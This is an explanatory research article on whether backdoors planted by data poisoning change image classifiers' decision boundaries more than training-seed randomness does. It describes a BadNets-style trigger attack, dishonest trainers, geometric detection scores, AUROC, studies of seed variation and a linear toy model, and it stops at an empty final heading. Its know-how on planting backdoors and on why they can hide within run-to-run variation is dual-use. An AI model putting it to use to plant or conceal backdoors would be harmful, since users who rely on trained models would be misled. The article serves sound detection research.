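# Do backdoors change a classifier's decision boundaries more than training randomness does?

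## What a backdoor, a decision boundary and a training seed are

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but a particular mark in the picture makes it return a label the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that labelled a stop sign "speed limit" when the sign had a special sticker on it. Many people download trained models or pay a company to train them, and they would like to check a model for backdoors without knowing what the mark looks like. One idea is to examine the model's geometry, meaning how it divides up the space of all possible images. However, two runs of the same training program also divide up that space differently, even when neither plants a backdoor.

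### Regions, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, among them "airplane", "frog" and "truck". Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network computes a score $p(c\,|\,x)$ for every label $c$ and returns the label with the highest score:

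$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \; p(c\,|\,x).$$

The decision region of a label is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives that label. A decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie for the highest score. Together, the regions cover every possible input, most of which look like television static.

The distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its label:

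$$d(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \,\}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a two-class linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the distance is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, that gives 20/5 = 4. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers search for small changes that flip the label. The size of any change they find is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

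### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker takes 150 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, stamps a 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". *BaDExpert* (2023) includes a configuration with the same position, size and number of stamped images. Someone then trains a network on the whole collection in the usual way. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on both the ordinary and the stamped images. The stamped images show frogs, trucks and ships and have little in common except the square, so the network can fit them by responding to the square.

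The square is the trigger and "airplane" is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 0.3%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

An attacker may instead be the person who does the training. In the setting Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a trainer the architecture and the data, gets back weights, and accepts them if accuracy on some held-out images is high enough. A dishonest trainer can poison the data, but can also change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. Many different networks can carry the same backdoor, and a trainer has far more freedom to choose among them than someone who only added 150 pictures to a dataset. A result about how poisoned data changes decision boundaries may therefore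 not hold for dishonest trainers.

Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images it puts in the target class. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained 25 clean CIFAR-10 models and three groups of 25 backdoored ones, using very faint triggers instead of a visible square. The clean models averaged 91.5% accuracy. The backdoored groups averaged 91.2% or 91.3%, with attack success between 97.4% and 99.0%. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) lists a lower success rate of 89.52% for a BadNets-style trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, with clean accuracy of 92.35%.

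### Where the randomness of training comes from

Training programs draw random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, went through the places where chance enters:

| Source | What differs between runs | Does a fixed seed control it? |
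|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The starting values of the weights | Yes |
| Mini-batch order | Which images the network processes together, and when | Yes |
| Augmentation | Random crops and flips of the training images | Yes |
| Random operations inside the network, such as dropout | Which units the program switches off at each step | Yes |
| Hardware arithmetic | Rounding in the last digits of each sum | No |

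The effect in the last row arises because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits its sums among thousands of parallel threads, and memory delays affect which threads finish first, so the order can vary between runs.

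With all other randomness fixed, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found perfect agreement between repeated runs on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. The paper calls this hardware effect unavoidable, which seems too strong. Summers and Dinneen switched it off in cuDNN, the low-level library their GPUs used, which reduced speed by about 15%. However, such switches work only within one GPU design, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that models trained on different designs can still give very different predictions at similar accuracy.

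Run-to-run variation means the differences between models trained with the same recipe that come only from these sources. The table includes rounding because training amplifies tiny differences. When Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by a single bit, the finished models varied nearly as much as they did from all the other sources combined.

### What a backdoor has to change

A working backdoor changes a classifier's decision regions by definition. Gu and colleagues require the backdoored model to label every input that contains the trigger differently from how an honestly trained model would. If the backdoor has a fixed target class, this requirement has to exclude images that already belonged to that class.

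The definition also limits how far an ordinary image can be from a decision boundary. If the backdoored model labels a frog correctly but labels the same image "airplane" once it is stamped with the square, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two images. The plain frog is therefore no farther from a boundary than the length of that line. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the square changes 27 numbers by at most 1 each, so the line is at most √27 ≈ 5.2 long. One of the triggers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a chessboard pattern too faint to see, has a length of only 0.2.

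This upper bound on the distance may be useless, because clean networks often have a boundary very close to any given image. Gu and colleagues mention the earlier discovery of adversarial examples, which are imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. If a clean model already has a boundary much closer than 5.2 to the frog, the backdoor need not bring the boundary any closer. But a clean model might lack a shortcut, a single small change that moves inputs from many classes into the target class. A faint trigger that works on many classes is such a shortcut. If the trigger is large or complicated, it is less clear that a shortcut must exist.

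An examiner who doesn't have the trigger can look at ordinary images, their neighbourhoods, and the space between them. The open question is whether a backdoor also changes the decision boundary in those places, and by more than the boundary varies from one training run to another.

A backdoor alters the function a classifier computes, but by definition it only has to change the output on triggered inputs, and images stamped with a trigger are a small part of the input space. Whether the effect spreads to other inputs is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on the attack. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) therefore claims more than the definition supports when it states that all backdoor attacks by definition alter the model's global behaviour.

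### Why one pair of models is not enough

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) opens with a picture of one clean model beside one backdoored model. Each half shows a planar slice, which is a flat plane through three images, coloured by the label the model gives at each point. In the backdoored half, the regions around the three images are smaller and are surrounded by a region labelled "airplane". The backdoor may well have caused this difference, but two clean models would also produce different slices, and we can't tell from a single pair how different those would be.

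Training both models from the same seed does not fix this. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a mini-batch of 512 images contains about 1.5 altered ones on average, so the two runs will almost certainly receive different updates within the first few steps. From then on, the instability that Summers and Dinneen found with a one-bit change applies here too. The differences between the finished models mix the effects of the backdoor with those of the amplified disturbance.

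A fair test requires training many clean and many backdoored models and comparing them in pairs. The comparison uses a model distance, a number that measures how differently two models behave or how far apart their parameters are. The pairs fall into three groups: clean with clean, clean with backdoored, and backdoored with backdoored. Jia and colleagues sort their pairs this way when they repeat the same stretch of training on several servers. Their eight clean and eight backdoored models give 28, 64 and 28 pairs, respectively.

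The clean–clean distances measure run-to-run variation. If the clean–backdoored distances fall in the same range, the distance measure used can't distinguish the backdoor's effect from that variation. If they are larger, the backdoored–backdoored distances help explain why. Small distances among the backdoored models would suggest that backdoors push networks in a common direction, which an examiner could learn to look for. Large ones would suggest that each backdoor moves its network somewhere different, so an examiner could only notice that a model doesn't resemble the clean ones.

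The 28 clean–clean distances in such a test come from only eight models, so they are not independent observations. The clean and backdoored models should share an architecture and, as far as the attack allows, a training recipe. Otherwise the comparison will also reflect those differences. The attacker's choices add a source of variation that clean models lack. Wu and colleagues note that attack success often fluctuates a lot when the attacker picks the images to poison at random. Xiang and colleagues dealt with this by drawing new images and generating a new pattern for each backdoored model.

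### AUROC: how well a score separates the two kinds of model

Two groups of models can differ on average even when it is hard to tell which group a single model came from. In Xiang and colleagues' results, the average accuracies of clean and backdoored models differ by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, and the reported spread within each group is 0.3 points. With 25 models per group, that gap is probably not due to chance. But if a single model has 91.3% accuracy, you can infer very little from that about whether it is backdoored.

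Most detection papers propose a geometric signature, a measurable property of regions or boundaries that supposedly differs between backdoored and clean models, and turn it into a suspicion score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well this score separates the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Ties usually count as one half, a convention given in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

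Suppose three backdoored models score 9, 7 and 4, and three clean ones score 6, 3 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored models with scores of 9 and 7 score higher than all three clean models, and the one with a score of 4 scores higher than two of them. The backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. An uninformative score would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score tends to rank clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

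The name comes from a curve. Pick a threshold $t$ and flag every model that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged. Sliding $t$ from high to low traces one rate against the other. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that the area under this curve is the ranking probability. Writing $f_n$ for the density of the clean scores,

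$$\text{AUROC} = \int \text{tpr}(t)\, f_n(t)\, dt.$$

The integral is the average fraction of backdoored models that score above the threshold when the threshold is set to each clean model's score in turn.

Suppose someone used low clean accuracy as the suspicion score in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. If the accuracies are normally distributed, with the reported spread as the standard deviation, the AUROC is between about 0.68 and 0.76. This is better than chance but far too weak to conclude that a model is backdoored. AUROC also does not determine the threshold, which someone with one model and no clean models to compare it with would still have to choose.

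One clean and one backdoored model are too few to test a score, because the AUROC is either 0 or 1 unless the two models score the same, even if the score is worthless. With three of each, a worthless score still separates them perfectly one time in twenty. For their actual test, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks, using different initializations and seeds, on every combination of dataset and architecture they tried.

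## How much clean models differ when only the randomness of training changes

Clean models trained with the same recipe reach almost the same accuracy, but they make different mistakes and have different decision boundaries.

### Accuracy from seed to seed

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 seconds with each of 10,000 seeds. Test accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard also trained 500 networks for twice as long, and their accuracy ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Most runs were much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points in both experiments. The spread did not shrink after accuracy had stopped rising, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

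Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this idea with many more runs, training a similar network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With 64 epochs, or passes through the training data, the average accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some pairs of seeds therefore differ by more than one point, but if the accuracies are normally distributed, only about two random pairs in a million do.

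Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half did hardly better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average. A seed that produced a better network should have helped on both halves, so the differences in accuracy came mostly from which images happened to be in the test set. This holds only for fully trained networks. After 4 epochs, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so part of the spread among Picard's 30-second runs may reflect real differences between the networks.

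The same data give an estimate of how much the networks really differ in quality. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify test image $i$. If errors on different images are independent of each other, the variance of the test error over $n$ images is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the 64-epoch networks this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences between networks, which have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2} \approx 0.034$ points. Jordan gets 0.033 from the unrounded data. The accuracy of these networks on an unlimited supply of new images would therefore vary by only about 0.03 points from run to run.

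If true accuracy varied as little in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, an examiner who had a large enough test set and knew exactly what accuracy the clean recipe gives could detect the drop of 0.2 or 0.3 points in their backdoored groups.

True accuracy is not always this stable. Jordan found a similarly small value, 0.034 points, for networks trained and tested on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When he tested the same networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, the value rose to 0.257 points. Runs that are equally good on familiar images can differ more on unfamiliar ones, so an examiner who tests a model with unusual inputs should expect more variation between runs.

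### Equal accuracy with different boundaries

Two of Jordan's test images illustrate independent errors. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. The list of misclassified images changes with every run, but the total number of errors barely changes because independent variations across many images average out.

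How much of the list changes follows from the figures above. Two runs differ on image $i$, one right and the other wrong, with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Averaged over the test set, this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) = 2n\sigma^2 = 2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.00145^2 \approx 0.042.$$

Each network misclassifies about 558 test images. Both networks misclassify roughly 350 of these, and each misclassifies about 210 that the other classifies correctly. So there are about 420 test images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong.

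For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, and the correct boundary is the vertical line through the middle. One model's boundary is a straight line that runs from 0.1 left of the correct line at the bottom edge to 0.1 right of it at the top. The model misclassifies the inputs in the two thin triangles between these lines. Each triangle has an area of ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the model's error rate is 5%. A second model's boundary is the mirror image of the first, so its error rate is also 5%. The two models' triangles don't overlap, so the models disagree on 10% of inputs even though they are equally accurate.

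Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, draw the same kind of picture to argue that accuracy hides differences between runs. Their measure also reflects how strongly a network prefers one label to another. For a two-class network, they take the gap between the two scores on every test image and compare the distribution of these gaps with the average distribution over many runs. The measure is roughly the share of test images they must discount before the two distributions pass as the same. They report that it reveals more than accuracy or the rate of disagreement alone. However, it ignores which gap belongs to which image, so two networks could get identical results and still have different boundaries.

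### How often two runs disagree

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define a quantity for the disagreement itself. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the weights from two independent runs of one recipe, and $f_\theta(x)$ the label that the first network gives to input $x$. The algorithm decision boundary variability is

$$AV = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x)\neq f_{\theta'}(x)\}\big].$$

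The bracket equals 1 if the two networks disagree on $x$ and 0 if they agree. Its average over inputs and pairs of runs is the probability that two runs disagree on a random input. The inputs come from the distribution of natural images, so moving the boundary through a region that contains no such images doesn't change this probability.

Here is a calculation with three runs and ten inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
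|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Run A | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| Run B | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| Run C | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |

All three runs are 80% accurate. A and B agree on every input. A and C disagree on inputs 1, 2, 9 and 10, and so do B and C. The three disagreement rates are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average to about 0.27. The boundaries of A and B may still differ, but none of the ten inputs lies between them.

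Disagreement and test error constrain each other. Suppose that, for some input, a share $p$ of all runs gives the correct label. Two runs are both correct with probability $p^2$, and in that case they agree, so the probability of agreement is at least $p^2$. The average of $p^2$ over inputs is at least the square of the average of $p$, which is one minus the test error $R$. This gives $1-AV \geq (1-R)^2$, or in the form that Lei and colleagues prove,

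$$R \geq 1-\sqrt{1-AV}.$$

In the toy example, the right-hand side is about 0.14, and the actual error is 0.2. The inequality also means that accurate networks can't disagree very often on natural images. At 5% error, their disagreement rate is at most 9.75%. But a low disagreement rate puts no upper limit on the error, because runs that all make the same mistakes never disagree, even if their error is high.

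In practice, the disagreement rate between two runs is often nearly equal to their average error, because of class-wise calibration. Calibration means, for example, that among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% really are cats. Let $q_c$ be the share of runs that give an image the label $c$. Two runs disagree on the image with probability $\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)$. If the image belongs to class $c$, a random run gets it wrong with probability $1-q_c$. Under calibration, images with a given $q_c$ belong to class $c$ with probability $q_c$, so the average error is also the average of $\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)$. Jordan credits Jiang and colleagues with discovering in 2021 that trained networks are approximately calibrated in this way. This implies that his own networks, with an error of 5.6%, also disagree on about 5.6% of test images. That figure includes the 4.2% calculated above, and the rest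 are images to which both networks give wrong but different labels.

The experiments by Lei and colleagues fit this. They trained three convolutional architectures, ten times per setting, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version. To get enough fresh inputs, they had an image generator produce 100,000 synthetic pictures for each dataset, so their disagreement rates depend somewhat on how realistic the generator was. Settings with lower test accuracy had more disagreement. For one architecture, ResNet-18, disagreement fell along with the test error as training went on, and it was lower for networks trained on more images. (In a comparison of 50 architectures, the paper gives a rank correlation above 0.9 between disagreement and accuracy and calls it positive. This is probably a slip, since its other results show a negative correlation.)

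Augmentation also reduced disagreement. Jordan later found a similar effect on how much accuracy varies between runs. He lowered average accuracy to about 87.5% in two ways, by removing augmentation or by removing 80% of the training images. The variance in accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images.

### Planar slices and the reproducibility score

An examiner looking for a backdoor may care about the space between natural images, which $AV$ leaves out. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks there using planar slices. They build a slice as follows:

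1. Draw three random training images $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$.
2. Take the two differences $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$ and $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$. Together with $x_1$ they define a plane.
3. Use $v_1$ as the first axis. For the second axis, subtract from $v_2$ the part that points along $v_1$, so that the axes are at right angles.
4. Lay a grid of points over the plane, ask the network for a label at each point, and colour the point by that label.

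With the starting point and the scaling written out, the points are

$$x(\alpha,\beta) = x_1 + \alpha\, s\, v_1 + \beta\left(v_2 - \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|^2}\,v_1\right), \qquad -0.1 \leq \alpha,\beta \leq 1.1.$$

The factor $s = \max(1, |v_1\cdot v_2|/\|v_1\|^2)$ widens the picture when the third image would otherwise fall outside its right-hand edge. Suppose the images have two pixels, with $x_1 = (0,0)$, $x_2 = (4,0)$ and $x_3 = (2,3)$. The part of $v_2$ along $v_1$ is $(2,0)$, which leaves $(0,3)$ for the second axis, and $s = 1$. The first image is at $\alpha=\beta=0$, the second at $\alpha=1, \beta=0$, and the third at $\alpha=0.5, \beta=1$.

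Points inside the triangle formed by the three images are blends of them. The triangle covers at most 35% of the rectangle, so most of the picture shows extrapolations, some with pixel values that no photograph could have. Even so, the plane stays closer to natural images than a random plane does. Somepalli and colleagues found large uniform regions with hardly any structure in slices made from images with shuffled pixels. They also proved that a network whose output changes smoothly enough must be nearly constant over most of the input space.

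The reproducibility score of two networks is the share of points on which they give the same label, averaged over many slices:

$$\text{score}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{slices}}\left[\frac{\text{number of points where } f_{\theta_1} \text{ and } f_{\theta_2} \text{ agree}}{\text{number of points in the slice}}\right].$$

Somepalli and colleagues used 500 slices with 2,500 points each, or 1.25 million inputs. Their score is one minus a disagreement rate like $AV$, but measured at points on slices instead of on natural images. They compare it to "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but the formula gives the fraction of points on which the models agree. An agreement of 83.7% would correspond to an intersection over union of 72%.

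The table shows their scores for pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from different runs, with the average test accuracy in brackets. ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. MLP-Mixer and the vision transformer (ViT) cut the image into patches. SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms, and SAM is an addition that steers training towards weights where the error stays low if they change slightly.

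| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% (93.0%) | 83.7% (95.3%) | 87.2% (95.7%) |
| VGG | 81.2% (92.9%) | 80.9% (93.1%) | 84.2% (93.9%) |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% (82.2%) | 66.5% (82.0%) | 68.1% (82.2%) |
| ViT | 69.6% (70.9%) | 75.1% (75.5%) | 75.2% (74.7%) |

Somepalli and colleagues emphasise how similar the runs are, and in their pictures the large regions around the three images look alike from one seed to the next. For finding backdoors, the remaining disagreement matters at least as much. Two ordinary ResNet-18 runs trained with SGD give different labels at 16.3% of the points. Their test error is 4.7%, so by the inequality above they can disagree on at most about 9.2% of natural test images. The boundary between images therefore varies more than test predictions suggest.

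Changing only the training algorithm shifts ResNet-18's reproducibility score by more than seven points, so it matters that the clean models in a comparison are trained with the same recipe as the suspect model. Adam scores slightly higher than SGD for VGG and MLP-Mixer, so the paper's summary that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries is too general. Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean higher reproducibility, since ViT has lower accuracy than MLP-Mixer in every column but a higher reproducibility score.

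Wider convolutional networks, which have more filters per layer, had higher scores. The widest in the study, a WideResNet with 30 times the standard number of filters, was the most reproducible. The convolutional architectures had closely similar regions, with or without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Fully connected networks, MLP-Mixer and ViT had clearly different regions. For example, in a slice through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

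A small experiment in the appendix comes close to the question of backdoors because it compares the effect of a deliberate change in training with that of the seed. The change was mixup, a training method that adds blends of two images and their labels. ResNet-18 networks trained with and without mixup agreed on 77.4% of the points, less than two ordinary runs did with any of the three algorithms. For ViT, agreement was 80.8%, higher than any ViT score in the table. The paper doesn't specify whether the compared networks shared their starting weights, so the ViT comparison may not be fair. Still, it shows that a deliberate change to the training procedure need not lower agreement below the level that seeds produce. Other changes do have a clear effect. When Somepalli and colleagues trained a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", the student's regions resembled the teacher's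 more than those of an identically initialized network trained in the usual way did, in almost every combination they tried.

### Networks barely large enough for their data

Runs can stop agreeing when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, a size called the interpolation threshold. To find it, Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths $k$, where the standard network has $k=64$. They did this first with correct labels and then with label noise, giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels.

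Among the narrow networks trained with label noise, test error was lowest at $k=4$. It rose to a peak at $k=10$, then fell again as the networks got wider, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, the slices broke up into many small regions. Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected regions in 1,000 slices per network and found a sharp maximum near the threshold. The small regions were in different places in each run, so the reproducibility score dropped sharply at the peak, while narrower and wider networks had high scores. With correct labels, the score dipped only slightly, and the number of regions had a smaller peak around $k=7$.

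Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragmentation consists of oscillations that fitting the data doesn't require. The measurements don't support the explanation that the errors come from small islands of the wrong label, which a network has to create around mislabelled images. Wide networks also fit nearly all the mislabelled images, and as width increased, the distance from those images to the edge of their region grew while the test error fell. At $k=10$ the network can only just fit the correctly labelled images and still misses some of the mislabelled ones, and small differences between runs then have large effects. Wider networks learn smoother boundaries that are more alike between runs.

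Lei and colleagues found a related pattern over training time instead of width. When 20% of the labels were wrong, disagreement between runs fell, rose while the networks were fitting the mislabeled images, and then fell again.

The stamped images in a poisoned dataset also have wrong labels, which could make the boundary less reproducible, but probably not by much. The poisoning rate in the earlier example was 0.3%, far below 20%. A network can also fit all the stamped images by responding to the trigger, whereas it has to memorise randomly mislabelled images one by one. In addition, standard ResNet-18 networks are much wider than the threshold. For a small network trained on noisy data, however, clean models could differ so much that the variation hides almost any effect of a backdoor.

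### Initialization or mini-batch order

If most of the variation came from one source, an examiner could hold that source fixed and compare models more precisely. Studies have reached different conclusions about which source matters most. As Jordan summarises them, Fort and colleagues, using a learning rate below the best one, found in 2019 that mini-batch order affected predictions less than initialization did. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reported in 2021 that fixing the order made no difference, while fixing the initialization reduced disagreement. In the same year, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the order mattered more than initialization.

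Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a one-bit change may explain this. If a tiny disturbance grows into nearly the full amount of variation, any single source of randomness is enough to produce it, and removing one source makes little difference while others remain. Jordan repeated the experiment in 2023 and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts. The planar slices are consistent with this explanation. When Somepalli and colleagues kept the initialization fixed and changed only the order of the data, the score depended on width in much the same way as when they changed the initialization, including the collapse near the threshold.

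The contradictory rankings may come from differences in learning rate, training length and the quantity measured. Sharing an initialization may make two models somewhat more alike, but there is no good reason to expect it to remove most of the variation.

### Distances to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, study the boundary around individual images instead of between them. For each image, they search for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel it, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on, up to 50 directions. They also measure the distance to the boundary along random directions within the space that these changes span. They then calculate how strongly the boundary curves at the points they have found.

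The measurements covered 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the reported figures imply that 46 of the images had a boundary within an L2 distance of 0.1, 98 within 0.25, and all 100 within 0.5. Every image had ten mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was no more than 0.5 away. The 3 × 3 square's length of up to 5.2, on the same pixel scale, is therefore too large to put a useful limit on how close the boundary must be. Even a trigger of length 0.2 is longer than the distance to the nearest boundary for many images.

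Paiton and colleagues found that these distances and curvatures depended much more on the training method than on the architecture. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it, moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. Lei and colleagues found that adversarial training also increases the disagreement between runs, so a boundary can be flatter and farther from the images but less reproducible.

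Paiton and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using five seeds for each training method. The lengths of the changes that reached the boundary varied less across seeds for a single image than across images for a single seed, so distance to the boundary depended more on the image than on the seed. Paiton and colleagues therefore considered one seed per CIFAR-10 network sufficient.

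That inference is weak because networks classify MNIST digits more easily than CIFAR-10 photographs and have boundaries much farther from them, so run-to-run variation could differ between the two datasets. Comparing seed variation with variation across images also doesn't show whether one can ignore the seed when looking for a backdoor. A backdoor might shift each image's distance to the boundary by an amount that is small compared with the differences between images but similar to the differences between seeds. The finding does suggest that it is better to compare the suspect and clean models on the same images, so that the large differences between images cancel out. Distance also leaves out direction. For example, two runs can both have a boundary 0.2 away from a frog, one with the cat class and the other with the deer class.

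These studies suggest that aggregate statistics are fairly stable when the training recipe stays the same. Well-trained networks have nearly equal true accuracy on familiar images, the large regions in their slices look similar, and, at least on MNIST, each image keeps a roughly typical distance from the boundary. The exact location of the boundary, the list of misclassified images and the label at any particular point between images all change from seed to seed. A backdoor that shifts an average over many images in a consistent direction could therefore stand out even if the shift is small. A backdoor that only moves the boundary is much harder to recognise, because a new seed does that too.

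## What mathematical models predict about a backdoored classifier's boundary

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how far a backdoor moves the decision boundary and compare that with how far chance moves it. The result depends on the number of input dimensions and on whether the examiner knows the trigger.

### A flat boundary with a backdoor

This example is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Two classes of points have the Gaussian distributions $N(+m, I)$ and $N(-m, I)$. Their centres are 2 units from the origin, on opposite sides, and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier takes $n = 10{,}000$ training points $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and its weight vector is the average of label times input:

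$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

The classifier labels a new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$, so its boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to $w$. Multiplying each point by its label turns both classes into one cloud around $+m$, so $w = m + \varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ in each direction. Each run draws new points and gets different sampling noise, which stands in for run-to-run variation.

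The backdoor adds 0.2 to the weights along a trigger direction $v$, a vector of length 1 at right angles to $m$. In $d$ dimensions the squared length of the noise is about $d/10{,}000$, so the typical angles follow from

$$\cos(\text{clean, clean}) \approx \frac{4}{4 + d/n}, \qquad \cos(\text{clean, backdoored}) \approx \frac{4}{\sqrt{(4 + d/n)(4.04 + d/n)}}.$$

| | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
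|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise | 0.1 | 1 |
| Angle between two clean runs | 4.0° | 36.9° |
| Angle between a clean and a backdoored run | 7.0° | 37.2° |
| Shift along $v$, in standard deviations of the noise | 20 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy of a clean model | 97.71% | 96.32% |
| Clean accuracy of a backdoored model | 97.66% | 96.26% |

The angles for individual pairs differ from these averages by roughly 0.3°. In 100 dimensions, the angle therefore separates the two kinds of pair easily. In 10,000 dimensions, the backdoor adds only 0.3°, about the same as this variation between pairs, so a suspicion score based on the angle to one clean model would have an AUROC of about 0.8.

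An examiner who knew $v$ could easily detect the backdoor in either case, because the weight along $v$ is 0.2 in the backdoored model and within a few hundredths of zero in clean models. Without $v$, the examiner could look for the direction in which the weights differ most from $m$. In 10,000 dimensions, however, a clean model's noise has a length of 1, which is 100 standard deviations along its own direction, so the examiner would find a larger anomaly in every clean model than the one the backdoor causes. In 100 dimensions, the noise is only 10 standard deviations long, so the backdoor would cause the larger anomaly.

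To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $t v$ to an input, which raises its score by $0.2t$. The average point of the source class, $-m$, has a score of about $-4$, so a trigger of length 20 moves it to the boundary and about half of the source class across. In a clean model, the same trigger changes the score by only about 0.2, up or down at random. The backdoor hardly changes the shortest distance from $-m$ to the boundary, which falls from 2.00 to 1.99 in 100 dimensions. The trigger is therefore ten times as long as the shortest route.

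Clean accuracy barely changes because the two classes are equally dense at the best boundary, so shifting it slightly corrects about as many examples as it misclassifies. The loss of 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points would be very hard to notice with 10,000 test examples, since the choice of examples alone makes the measured accuracy vary by 0.15 percentage points or more.

### Trigger strength and poisoning rate

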